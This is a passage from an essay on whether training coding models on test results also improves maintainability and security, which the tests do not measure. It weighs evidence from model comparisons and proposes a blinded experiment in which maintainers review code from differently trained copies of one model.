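The opposing view is that a model trained on a wide enough range of tests will become a good engineer without much of this help. A trick that works on one project will usually fail on the next, so to pass hidden tests on thousands of unfamiliar projects, the model has to find the relevant code, follow how the parts fit together, and predict what a change will break. Those abilities are also most of what a programmer needs to write maintainable and secure code. The engineers at Microsoft who put coding ability first would probably find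 this plausible.

METR's maintainers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved on earlier models mainly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. Newer models also write secure code more often than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code far more often after a one-sentence reminder, so it had a good deal of skill it wasn't using.

None of this isolates the effect of tests, because developers also train models on human-written code, and many use human ratings or AI judges with rubrics. Any of these could improve code quality. Some evidence also suggests that training for one quality can harm another, as CodeLlama wrote far fewer working programs after its security training.

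An experiment could directly test whether training on test results also improves qualities of code that the tests don't measure. It would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one using test results alone and the other also using experienced maintainers' judgments. Other maintainers would then review code from both copies and the original model, without knowing which model wrote it. If skill transfers broadly, the copy trained on test results alone should improve nearly as much as the other in the unmeasured qualities. The studies of finished models can't answer this question, because they compare models that differ in many ways.

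The result might depend on the tasks. Very experienced engineers told Li and colleagues that they had learned to make trade-offs by going through several releases and suffering from their own mistakes. A model trained on single patches never has to build on its own design, because each task ends as soon as the tests pass. Training on long series of changes, like those in SlopCodeBench, would let later tests reward good early decisions. This could teach a model to write somewhat more maintainable code without a rubric, but each attempt would take much longer, and the training would have to connect a failure at the eighth step with a choice at the second. People would also have to choose changes that resemble those real projects need.

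If skill did transfer, developers couldn't tell from the test scores, since a model with poor design habits could score just as well. They would need maintainers and security experts to examine a sample of each new model's work.
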